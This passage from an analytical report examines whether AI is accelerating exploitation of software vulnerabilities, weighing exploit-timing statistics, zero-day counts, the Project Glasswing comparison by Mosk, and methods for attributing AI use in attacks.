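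jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticises the project for covering a tiny fraction of all vulnerabilities and for a definition that "devolves quickly" on inspection. The complaint about coverage is fairly weak, since attackers never exploit most flaws. The one about the definition is stronger. The blog quotes the Clock as measuring the time to "confirmed exploitation", but the Clock's own description of its purpose refers to the first working exploit. A researcher can publish a working exploit that no attacker ever uses.

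### What a fixed window shows

The simplest way to correct for censoring is to observe every cohort for the same length of time. An analyst can count only the flaws that attackers exploit within 31 days of publication, so that older cohorts don't show more exploitation just because they have been observed for longer.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether exploitation sped up in early 2026. It found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year. The comparable figures for 2024 and 2025 were 196 and 194. The number of published CVEs had risen by 45% in six months, so attackers were exploiting a smaller share of new flaws within 31 days.

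VulnCheck's better-known statistics are harder to interpret. The share of exploited flaws with evidence that they were exploited on or before the day their CVE was published rose from 23.6% in 2024 to nearly 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine described the rise as an acceleration, but Garrity, whose 2025 report contains the same figures, called the timing of exploitation "highly consistent" with 2024.

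In 2026 the share and the median pointed in opposite directions. Fewer flaws had been exploited by publication day, which looks like a slowdown, yet the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how both could happen:

| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
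|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share exploited within a month (the top two rows combined) hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026. The median fell mainly because flaws more than two years old became a smaller part of the list, which is another composition effect. These figures group flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared rather than when the CVE was published, so a batch of old flaws can raise the median in any year.

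The list also depends on who is looking for attacks. VulnCheck added a large new source, CrowdSec, in 2025, and began using evidence from its own decoy machines that October. It also published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws, in some cases through a partnership with Shadowserver, an organisation that watches for attacks across the internet. When somebody creates a CVE record because attacks are already under way, the flaw counts as exploited by publication day. More records of this kind would raise the share even if attackers behaved the same way.

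The average time to exploitation also depends on how hard the flaws are to exploit. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. Many of these flaws are in WordPress plugins. Help Net Security describes a plugin flaw from 2023 that attackers exploited soon after an exploit appeared, because it was simple to attack automatically. Attackers took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and published exploits, because they had to get past several layers of protection. If a list gains more flaws like the plugin flaw and fewer like the Fortinet one, its average time to exploitation will fall.

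### What the exploitation dates record

All these series depend on knowing when exploitation began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tested how far open data can establish that date. In November 2026 they traced every date for the 3,758 exploited flaws in their database back to the record it came from.

Disclosure dates were available for 98% of the flaws, but only 590 flaws (15.7%) had dated evidence of a patch. Many of the others have a patch, but no machine-readable record of when it came out. The patch dates that do exist are often late, because more than half come from Red Hat, which distributes other people's software. Red Hat records when its own customers received the fix, which could be months after the original developers released it.

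The exploitation dates were more of a problem:

| Where the exploitation date came from | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A catalogue's listing date | 2,401 |
| First-hand observation, nearly all by Shadowserver's decoy machines | 875 |
| Posts on Telegram channels, sorted by a language model | 343 |
| Other reports, many of them copied from catalogues | 137 |

So for almost two thirds of the flaws, the date of "first exploitation" is the date when somebody added the flaw to a list. Catalogues often add flaws in bulk. CISA's catalogue listed 287 on its first day, and an import of Shadowserver's history added 324 on one day in October 2023. In all, 1,041 exploitation dates fell on such backlog days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that exploitation of these flaws had begun earlier, often by years.

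Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then compared patch dates with dates of exploitation evidence for the 590 flaws that had both. They set aside 135 because of backlog days and could not establish the order for another 89. For 307 flaws the patch came first, by a median of 188 days. For the other 59, exploitation evidence came first, by a median of 7.6 days. The closeness of that last figure to Mandiant's average of seven days before a patch is a coincidence, because it leaves out every flaw patched before exploitation and, for 50 of the 59, counts from a catalogue listing.

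Evidence of exploitation before disclosure was rarer still. Among flaws where the order of exploitation and disclosure was clear, about 3% (69 of 2,458) had such evidence. Mandiant, by contrast, classed 70% of its 2023 flaws as zero-days. Its figure is probably closer to the truth for the flaws it covers, because its investigators look hard for the first attack, while a catalogue may list a flaw long after that attack. But Mandiant covers far fewer flaws, and investigators are more likely to be called in for serious attacks, where zero-days may be more common.

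Labelling errors can change these numbers greatly. In a first measurement on 28 October, 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%, came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The software that collected these entries had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and the median delay between exploitation and a later patch from 39.5 days to 10.6. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a smaller error in another catalogue, which had used the CVE record's publication time for 11% of its listing dates. Those placeholders had more than doubled the count of flaws exploited before disclosure.

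The Zero Day Clock may have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber lists XDB, VulnCheck's database of exploit code, among its sources. If XDB entries count as exploitation, the 54% of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure will include some for which a researcher had published code. This matters more as AI makes exploit code easier to produce, because more published exploits would shorten the Clock's measured time from disclosure to exploitation even if attacks did not increase.

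### How much of the fall came before AI agents?

Even taken at face value, most of the decline in the popular series came too early for AI to be the main cause. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. The Zero Day Clock's median had fallen 91% from its starting value by 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and more than 99% by 2023.

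Mayoral-Vilches dates the first demonstration of a single AI agent exploiting real flaws to April 2024. An agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has overturned the assumptions behind European security law, but accepts that the time between disclosure and exploitation was shrinking before such agents appeared.

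Attackers also exploited some flaws very quickly before language models existed. Metrick and colleagues listed two flaws that attackers exploited within hours of a patch in 2018, and nine that showed signs of attack within two days of exploit code becoming public. A single report of a flaw exploited within hours is therefore weak evidence that AI was involved.

AI could still explain some of the change since 2024, but Mandiant, whose average is usually cited as evidence, does not make that claim for 2025. It found that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their work, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from human error and weak systems.

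The evidence for 2026 is mixed. VulnCheck's fixed-window count shows no acceleration up to the end of June, but on 30 September Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. Both could be right, because VulnCheck's data end before the release of the strongest open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and before Google found the system that turned new patches into attacks automatically. A count of flaws can also miss some kinds of acceleration. If AI lets ten groups instead of one exploit a flaw in its first week, the date of first exploitation may not change.

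### A version that could show an AI effect

A more useful measurement would start from the stage that AI is most likely to change, which is turning a published fix into a working exploit. For each n-day, it would be:

patch-to-exploit time = W − P

Here P is the date the vendor released the patch, and W is the date a working exploit was first seen in an attack. Leaving out zero-days removes the largest composition effect, but it takes some work. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) notes that neither CISA's catalogue nor the CVE programme records whether a flaw was a zero-day. The date a researcher published an exploit should go in a separate column.

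W should come from someone who saw the attack, such as an investigator or the operator of a decoy machine. Decoys record only attacks aimed at them, and only from the day they start monitoring for a particular flaw. If the network of decoys grows, the dates will get earlier. Analysts could check for this effect by repeating the calculation with only the decoys that ran throughout the period.

Analysts would then group the flaws by the quarter in which they were patched and report the share exploited within, say, 7, 30 and 90 days. A quarter would enter the 30-day series only once at least 30 days had passed since the last of its patches. The share should be of all serious flaws patched in a fixed list of widely used products, not only those exploited so far. Otherwise exploitation would again look faster in recent quarters, because flaws exploited later would be missing from the total. A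 fixed list also stops a surge in AI-discovered flaws in other products from diluting the result.

The last step is to split the flaws by difficulty. Specialists who don't know when attackers struck could estimate how many days a skilled person would need to write a reliable exploit for each flaw. The simple plugin flaw would be in the easy group and the Fortinet flaw in the hard group. AI could save attackers weeks on hard flaws but little time on easy ones, which they could already exploit within hours.

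If attackers start exploiting hard-to-exploit flaws sooner while the timing for easy ones stays the same, a shortage of exploit-writing skill has probably eased, and AI would be the leading explanation. If they exploit both kinds sooner, the cause is more likely to be something that affects every attack, such as better scanning for targets or closer cooperation between criminal groups. If they exploit only the easy flaws sooner, that would suggest they have automated more of the work that never needed much skill.

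This would take a lot of data. Suppose attackers used to exploit 10% of hard flaws within 30 days of the patch and now exploit 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, analysts would need about 196 hard flaws in each cohort. Mandiant's 2023 study had 41 n-days of all kinds. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, only 22 flaws have both a dated patch and a first-hand exploitation date, and those are spread over many years. Public data therefore can't support a quarterly alarm, although detecting a much larger jump, from 10% to 50%, would take only about 17 hard flaws per cohort.

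Even with a clear result, investigators would also have to record who used each exploit first to tell whether existing attackers had become more productive or the ability to exploit flaws had spread to new attackers.

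## Are more unknown flaws being found and exploited, and by whom?

If AI made it much easier to find flaws that nobody else knows about (zero-days), attackers should be using more of them. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with about eight a month in 2025. But this count depends on what defenders notice as well as what attackers do, and AI has changed the work of both.

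### How a zero-day enters the count

An attacker has to use the flaw, somebody has to catch the attack and work out how it succeeded, and somebody has to publish the finding:

zero-days counted = zero-days used × share caught × share published

Suppose attackers use 40 zero-days in a month. Defenders catch 30% of them and publish two thirds of what they catch, so the published count is 8. The count would double to 16 if attackers used 80, but also if they still used 40 and defenders caught 60%. These numbers are invented because nobody knows how many zero-days attackers use.

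One investigation can add several zero-days to the count of flaws known to be exploited. In October 2026 the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity to a fully patched Ivanti remote-access device. Volexity found three zero-day exploits, according to *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* (Greig, 2026). Without that investigation, the count would have been three lower, even though the attackers would have been just as capable.

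Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the vendor publicly releases a patch (Tarre, 2026, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*). This includes some flaws that the attackers didn't discover, because a researcher may describe a flaw in public before the vendor has patched it. AI could therefore raise the zero-day count by helping attackers write exploits faster, even if it found no new flaws.

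### Why the yearly totals showed no trend

Google's totals are the best-known series. They change after publication, because investigators keep discovering old attacks:

| Year | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106 | 100 or fewer |
| 2022 | – | 63 |
| 2023 | 97, then 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | – |

The earlier figures for 2021 and 2023 come from *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024). The 98 for 2023, the 75 for 2024 and the total for 2022 come from *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (ThaiCERT, 2025). The others come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The later figure for 2021 is an inference from that report, which calls 2023 the record year, with 100, so Google must have lowered its figure for 2021 or changed what it includes.

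The revisions are small compared with the changes from year to year, but those changes could be due to chance. If attackers' zero-days were detected at a constant average rate of about 89 a year, chance alone would produce totals at least as uneven as 100, 78 and 90 about one time in four.

The totals also combine different kinds of target. By ThaiCERT's percentages, zero-days in products for individual users, such as phones and browsers, fell from about 62 in 2023 to 42 in 2024, while those in business products fell only from 36 to 33. The business figure rose to 43 in 2025, according to Tarre. Attackers had less success with, or less interest in, products for individual users in 2024, and more in business products in 2025. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues judged that the annual total was stabilising at 60 to 100.

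### What changed in 2026

By the end of August that judgement looked doubtful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September analysis covers flaws disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

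The monthly averages show more clearly where the growth was. The rows for n-days and for other risk ratings come from subtracting one published figure from another:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| N-days | about 3 | about 7 |
| Rated High Risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All other ratings | 8.3 | 8.3 |

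Google attributed the increase to rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The averages support the first part of this claim better than the second, since n-days account for roughly four of the seven additional flaws a month and zero-days for the other three. Mascellino (2026), *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, describes the rise in zero-days as marginal, but they rose from eight to 11 a month, an increase of more than a third.

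Attackers exploited four times as many High Risk flaws per month as in 2025, while the monthly number of other flaws they exploited stayed the same. Google rates a flaw High Risk if attackers can exploit it reliably, often on a wide scale, without having to overcome major obstacles. A change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It might partly reflect how analysts assign the ratings, since an analyst who has seen a flaw exploited knows more about how reliably attackers can exploit it.

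Attackers also had more High Risk flaws to choose from. Vendors and researchers disclosed 131 in January and 350 in August (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Google attributes the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing many flaws at once. A larger supply of good n-days could raise exploitation even if attackers' skills stayed the same.

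### How Google connects the rise to AI

AI could have contributed to this pattern through the attackers, the defenders, or both. Google thinks attackers may be using language models to compare versions of a program, read patches and adapt published exploit code, which would help mainly with n-days. This could plausibly explain the pattern, but the counts don't show which of the 141 flaws attackers exploited with AI.

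In at least one clear case, attackers exploited a flaw that a defender's AI had found. An AI research agent from Hacktron, working on its own, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more followed within a week. They could use the AI's discovery whether or not they had any AI of their own. Mascellino reports that Google considers confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

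AI is also changing which flaws come to light. Half of those that Google identified as probably AI-discovered allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. Among other flaws the share is 26%. The risk ratings differ as well:

| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
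| Higher | 3% | 3% |

Flaws found by AI are more likely than other flaws to be medium risk, but no more likely to be high risk. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers tend to point their agents at important infrastructure. It also warns that public records miss many AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

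Not all the growth in disclosures is due to AI. Greig cites CISA figures showing that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before AI agents could find many flaws. New kinds of software also add to the total. Google counted more than 1,500 disclosed flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, but had not yet seen attackers use a zero-day against AI infrastructure.

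### How unusual was August?

The August figure looks like the best evidence that attackers are finding more flaws. Suppose zero-days come to light independently of one another, at a steady average of λ a month. The probability of counting exactly k in a month is then given by the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

In a Poisson model with an average of 8 zero-days a month (λ = 8), a month with at least 22 has a probability of about 0.000033, so it would occur about once in 2,500 years.

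This makes August seem far more remarkable than it was, partly because nobody chose August in advance. Google's data cover 20 months, and a count of 22 in any of them would have attracted the same attention. The chance of at least one such month in 20 is about 7 in 10,000.

Zero-days also come in clusters. Attackers often need several flaws to break into one product, and an investigation that finds one tends to find the others. Ivanti's three are an example. According to 0dayNews, CISA added five flaws in Mitel's communications software to its catalogue together in November, after attacks that began before the vendor's advisory. If zero-days always came in pairs, an average of eight a month would be four pairs, and a count of 22 would require only 11.

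| Assumption | Chance of a month with 22 or more |
|---|---|
| Independent zero-days, one month chosen in advance | 3 in 100,000 |
| Independent zero-days, any of 20 months | 7 in 10,000 |
| Always in pairs, one month chosen in advance | 3 in 1,000 |
| Always in pairs, any of 20 months | 1 in 18 |
| Always in threes, any of 20 months | 1 in 9 |

The real cluster size is probably between one and two, because many zero-days turn up alone. August was therefore unusual, but hundreds of times less so than the first calculation suggests. An alarm based on monthly counts would have to allow for this clustering.

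Better detection would make a monthly count of 22 even less unusual. If defenders had begun to catch 50% more zero-days, the expected count would be 12 a month. The chance of 22 or more would then be 6 in 1,000, even assuming that zero-days are independent and the month was chosen in advance. Defenders have had good reason to look harder in 2026, and some have better tools.

All eight months together are a fairer test than August alone. They average 11 zero-days a month, or about 88 in total, compared with 90 in all of 2025. If the true rate were the same in both years, a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if zero-days arrived independently, and about 7% of the time if they arrived in pairs. Without August, the 2026 average drops to about 9.4 a month, which could easily be due to chance. This is moderate evidence that the count has risen, but most of it depends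 on August. Still, only 13 more zero-days from September to December would take 2026 past the record of 100.

Google's monthly series stops in August, and the evidence since then is individual cases, including two exploited zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products in September and the Ivanti and Mitel flaws in October and November. In October Microsoft also patched a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, including a Windows zero-day that attackers had already exploited (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). These cases add up to as many as 11 zero-days over three months. The true total could be higher, so they can't show whether the autumn rate was closer to eight a month or to 22.

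### What happened when some defenders got a better model first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides a way to study defenders separately, because attackers had no official access to the model involved, Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve launch partners got early access in April 2026, including Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and several network and security companies. IBM joined in May. The partners could use the model to search their own software and open-source software for flaws.

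Mosk treated this as a natural experiment, in which outside circumstances give something to one group but not another. He compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its models in September 2025, so none of them could join, even when the project expanded to about 150 more organisations in June. Many of the Chinese firms make products similar to those of the 13, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment. The Chinese firms had weaker AI tools of their own. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

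The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = change at Glasswing firms − change at Chinese firms

This removes anything that affected both groups equally. Mosk used logarithms to compare firms by proportional growth, whether they had five flaws or hundreds. The estimate was 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. This was an increase of about 36 per firm each month, on top of an average of 29. Flaws with serious consequences rose faster, to about two and a half times their earlier number.

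Mosk tested several ways the comparison could be misleading. China has required vendors to report flaws to the government since 2021. A tightening of those rules would have made the Glasswing firms look better, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after April rather than fewer. Mosk also found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

It is more certain that disclosures rose than by how much. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40%. That comparison ended in May, before any of those firms could have gained access through the expansion, so it missed the months with the most disclosures. Mosk found that the firms' own teams accounted for only about a third of the extra flaws, although their monthly finds rose from about four to 32 per firm. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled.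 Publicly available AI tools or greater public attention may explain some of that increase.

Mosk cites Epoch AI's finding that disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large technology firms also spiked after the launch, which supports the timing. More disclosures will probably follow. Anthropic's partners said they had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most were still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, so counts could keep rising for some time as vendors work through the backlog, regardless of what attackers do.

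### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

Mosk then looked at whether attackers exploited the additional flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share already exploited at publication fell by about 70%.

It would be natural to read this as a large victory for the defenders, but most of it is arithmetic. Thirteen firms disclosing 29 flaws each make 377 a month, of which attackers exploited about 5.3 within a month. If disclosures rise to 2.2 times that number and attackers still exploit 5.3 of them:

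- Before: 5.3 / 377 = 1.4%
- After: 5.3 / 829 = 0.6%

The share falls by about 0.8 points even though the number of exploited flaws hasn't changed. The estimate of 0.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.8, so this mechanical effect could account for the whole estimate.

Mosk calls the effect dilution. The flaws came from searching code, whereas many zero-days become public because someone caught an attack. Adding a large number of flaws found by searching code almost automatically lowers the share discovered through attacks.

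If defenders were fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, their products should have fewer exploited zero-days. Mosk found no such decline. The Glasswing firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

This doesn't rule out a benefit. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch, so any drop would come later. The numbers are also small. At about four zero-days a month, the Glasswing firms would expect 24 in six months, and the count would have to fall to 14 or fewer before chance became an unlikely explanation. Mosk's comparison can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction.

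There is somewhat better evidence that publishing so many flaws did little harm. Attackers can learn from each disclosure where to look, and a system that forecasts exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet the number that attackers exploited stayed the same, so an analyst who used published exploits to measure attacks would have wrongly reported a surge. A plausible reason is that attackers can use only so many flaws at a time and pick the most profitable.

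Mosk considers the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established, partly because only 13 firms received the model and Anthropic chose them. Chinese firms are also a weak comparison for exploitation. Only eight of their flaws had evidence of exploitation within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms, and investigators usually detect attacks on Chinese products much later. Some of the Glasswing firms run the teams that detect attacks on their own products, although Mosk saw the same pattern using CISA's catalogue alone. The study compares access to Mythos Preview with access to weaker AI, and it doesn't measure whether users installed the patches.

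### How exploitation can rise in one study and stay flat in another

Google found that attackers were exploiting two thirds more flaws per month, while Mosk found no change. They were measuring different things:

| | Google | Mosk's comparison of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flaws | All vendors | The 13 Glasswing firms, compared with 26 other large firms |
| Period | January 2025 to August 2026 | Flaws published from January 2024 to May 2026 |
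| Evidence of exploitation | Attacks recorded by Google | CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues |
| Measure | Exploited flaws per month | Flaws exploited within one, two or three months of publication |

The difference in period matters most for zero-days. Google counted about 88 from January to August 2026. At 2025's rate of 7.5 a month, it would have counted 60. About half of the excess came in August, and Mosk's comparison of numbers excludes flaws published that month.

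The choice of vendors could explain much of the rest. Microsoft, Google and Apple, all Glasswing partners, accounted for 44 of the 90 exploited zero-days Google counted in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. That is about 3.7 a month, close to Mosk's figure of four a month for the whole Glasswing group. If these vendors' count stayed level while Google's total rose to 11 a month, other vendors' zero-days must have risen from about four a month to seven. Google could confirm or refute this by publishing its 2026 count by vendor.

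Such a shift could have two explanations. Attackers may have moved to software whose makers lacked the best models, which would mean that Glasswing had protected its members at others' expense. Or attackers may have become better at finding flaws everywhere, while early access offset the effect on members' products. The second would be much stronger evidence that attackers' capability had changed. In Mosk's study, outside researchers did move to other software. After the launch, those who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Nobody has shown that attackers did the same.

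VulnCheck's figures are another reason not to rely on one count. It found evidence that 495 flaws were exploited in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as Google recorded in eight months, and its fixed-window count barely rose. Google's smaller list may be weighted towards the serious attacks that its investigators handle. If so, exploitation of the flaws most useful to attackers could have increased sharply while overall exploitation hardly changed, which would fit the risk ratings.

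### Who uses zero-days

If AI is spreading the ability to find unknown flaws, newcomers should start using zero-days. The record for 2025 is an incomplete baseline because Google could name a likely user for fewer than half of the 90 zero-days. SecurityWeek reports that spyware vendors, which sell surveillance tools, and Chinese groups were the leading users. At least 10 were attributed to Chinese-linked espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

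TechInformed reports that criminals seeking money used nine zero-days in 2025. Their share of the attributed cases was larger than in earlier years, but the number was no higher than in 2023, so it doesn't suggest that many new criminals had become able to use zero-days by the end of 2025. In the best-known case, actors linked to the established extortion brand CL0P exploited Oracle's business software weeks before there was a patch.

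Google expects this to change. In an April 2026 forecast, Charrier and colleagues wrote that AI would let attackers of all skill levels develop exploits, leading to mass exploitation and extortion campaigns. The following month, Google identified the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that a criminal had planned to use it widely. This case fits the forecast, but a series of new attackers would have to appear before it could be called a trend.

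Even a series of newcomers exploiting zero-days would not be enough evidence of an AI-driven jump in capability if they had bought their exploits. Spyware vendors exist because customers who can't find zero-days will pay for them. Attackers can also use stolen source code to find flaws without AI. Computer Weekly reports that the attackers behind the Brickstorm malware took code and development documents from technology companies, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. Investigators would therefore have to establish who found a flaw, as well as who used it.

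### What would point to attackers rather than defenders

Dividing zero-day counts by the effort spent looking for them would remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose a security firm finds 20 zero-days in 500 investigations one year and 32 in 800 the next. The count has risen by 60%, but the rate is four per hundred investigations in both years, so the firm has probably found more because it investigated more. If it had found 32 in 500 investigations in the second year, increased exploitation by attackers would be the more likely explanation. This comparison requires investigations that cover similar victims and use similar tools, because better detection software could also raise the rate.

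The time between a zero-day's first use and its detection would help to show whether defenders are getting better at catching zero-days or attackers are simply using more. Better detection should shorten that interval, but there is no reason to expect greater use alone to do so.

A third kind of evidence is independent rediscovery, when people who don't know of each other's work find the same flaw. It used to be uncommon. In RAND's pre-AI exploit records, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stock of flaws in a typical year. If AI multiplied the outsiders' search effort by m, and each additional search was as likely as the old ones to hit a given flaw, the yearly rate would be:

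rediscovery rate = 1 − (1 − 0.057)^m

Three times the effort would raise the rate to 16%, and ten times would raise it to 44%. The true rate could be higher if everyone used the same few models and those models tended to find the same flaws, or lower if people used the models to search different software.

Several unrelated groups using the same unpublished flaw would suggest that such flaws had become easier to find, whereas a single group using more zero-days could just be using up ones it had stockpiled. But The Record describes a 2025 flaw used by both the RomCom group and hackers connected to Evil Corp, and the overlap doesn't show that they found it separately. Chinese espionage groups share exploits, as Charrier and colleagues point out, which can look exactly like separate discovery. Different exploit code in each group's attacks would be better evidence of separate discovery, provided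 that the code didn't share an unusual method or mistake.

Undisclosed flaws found through Glasswing offer a more direct test. If attackers begin to exploit them before publication, they have probably found them independently, perhaps with an open-weight model of similar ability. Public records would reveal some of these cases, because each CVE record includes the date on which somebody reserved its identifier. Analysts could look for attacks that began between that date and publication, then exclude flaws that a vendor learned of from an attack and those whose reports someone leaked or stole. Mosk found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaws added by Glasswing, either before publication or in the three months afterwards. Through the spring of 2026, then, attackers and the best defensive model seem to have been finding largely different flaws.

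## How does anyone know that AI was used in an attack?

Counts of exploited flaws can't show which attacks involved AI. Investigators have to examine attacks individually, and their reports often merge three judgements. Actor attribution is the judgement of who carried out the attack. AI attribution is the judgement that the attacker used AI, and for which part of the work. The third judgement is whether AI did the step that made the attack succeed, because an attacker can give AI much of the work and still succeed by other means.

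In a case from July 2026, a summary seems to have wrongly attributed a data theft to AI. The summary is in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, and it says that AI-driven attacks "enabled rapid vulnerability exploitation and data exfiltration". But according to a longer explanation in the same entry, the attacks that the AI ran by itself failed because they couldn't get past authentication, and the hacker stole data through manual attacks with conventional methods. An AI system wrote both passages. Anyone who relied on the summary would record the case as a data theft by AI.

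### How analysts express confidence

Investigators seldom have proof, so they usually give their judgements with low, medium or high confidence. US intelligence agencies use "confidence" for the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and words such as "likely" for the probability that a claim is true. Security companies have borrowed this vocabulary but don't always keep the two meanings separate, and they rarely give a number, so a reader can't tell whether one company's "high confidence" means 80% or 99%.

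A confidence level also applies only to the claim it accompanies. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of attackers' AI use, reports only medium confidence that one attacker was a French speaker. But there was little doubt that the attacker used AI, because the researchers had recovered instructions the attacker wrote for an AI agent.

The most systematic public grading of AI attribution is a ledger of reported attacks, *AI Hacking Incidents*. Its creator, the security specialist Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced it in November. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) has three grades:

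| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model appears to have written |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or based on the attacker's own claim |

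This scheme is useful because it distinguishes observed AI use from inferred AI use. The grades don't indicate whether AI did the step that mattered, though the ledger separately records how much of each attack the AI ran. AI use can also be graded "confirmed" even if no one outside the investigating company has checked the evidence.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on AI use, starting with the most direct.

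| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own logs | What the user asked, what the model returned, and when | Work done by hand or with other models, and whether the output worked on the victim |
| Recovered prompts or agent instructions | The same for one computer, and often how skilled the user was | Anything in missing files, and whether the attacker used the output |
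| Exposed attacker servers | That AI messages, hacking tools and stolen data belonged to one operation | Which messages contributed to which break-in |
| Malware that calls a model | Which task the malware hands to AI | Who wrote the malware, and whether it ever worked on a victim |
| Coding style | That a model probably wrote the code | Who had the idea behind the code |
| Speed of activity | That software rather than a person issued the commands | Whether the software involved AI at all |

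Provider logs are the strongest evidence because they cover everything an account did and the attacker can't edit them. Outsiders normally can't see these logs, so recovered files may be more convincing to everyone except the provider.

Coding agents often save a history of the user's instructions on the computer where they run, and some attackers leave that computer open to the internet. Cisco Talos recovered one such history from someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions but had little idea how the code worked, and gave orders such as "remove the auth part, I don't want the auth stuff". Such a history is unusually good evidence for telling diffusion from a productivity gain, because it shows what the attacker couldn't have done alone.

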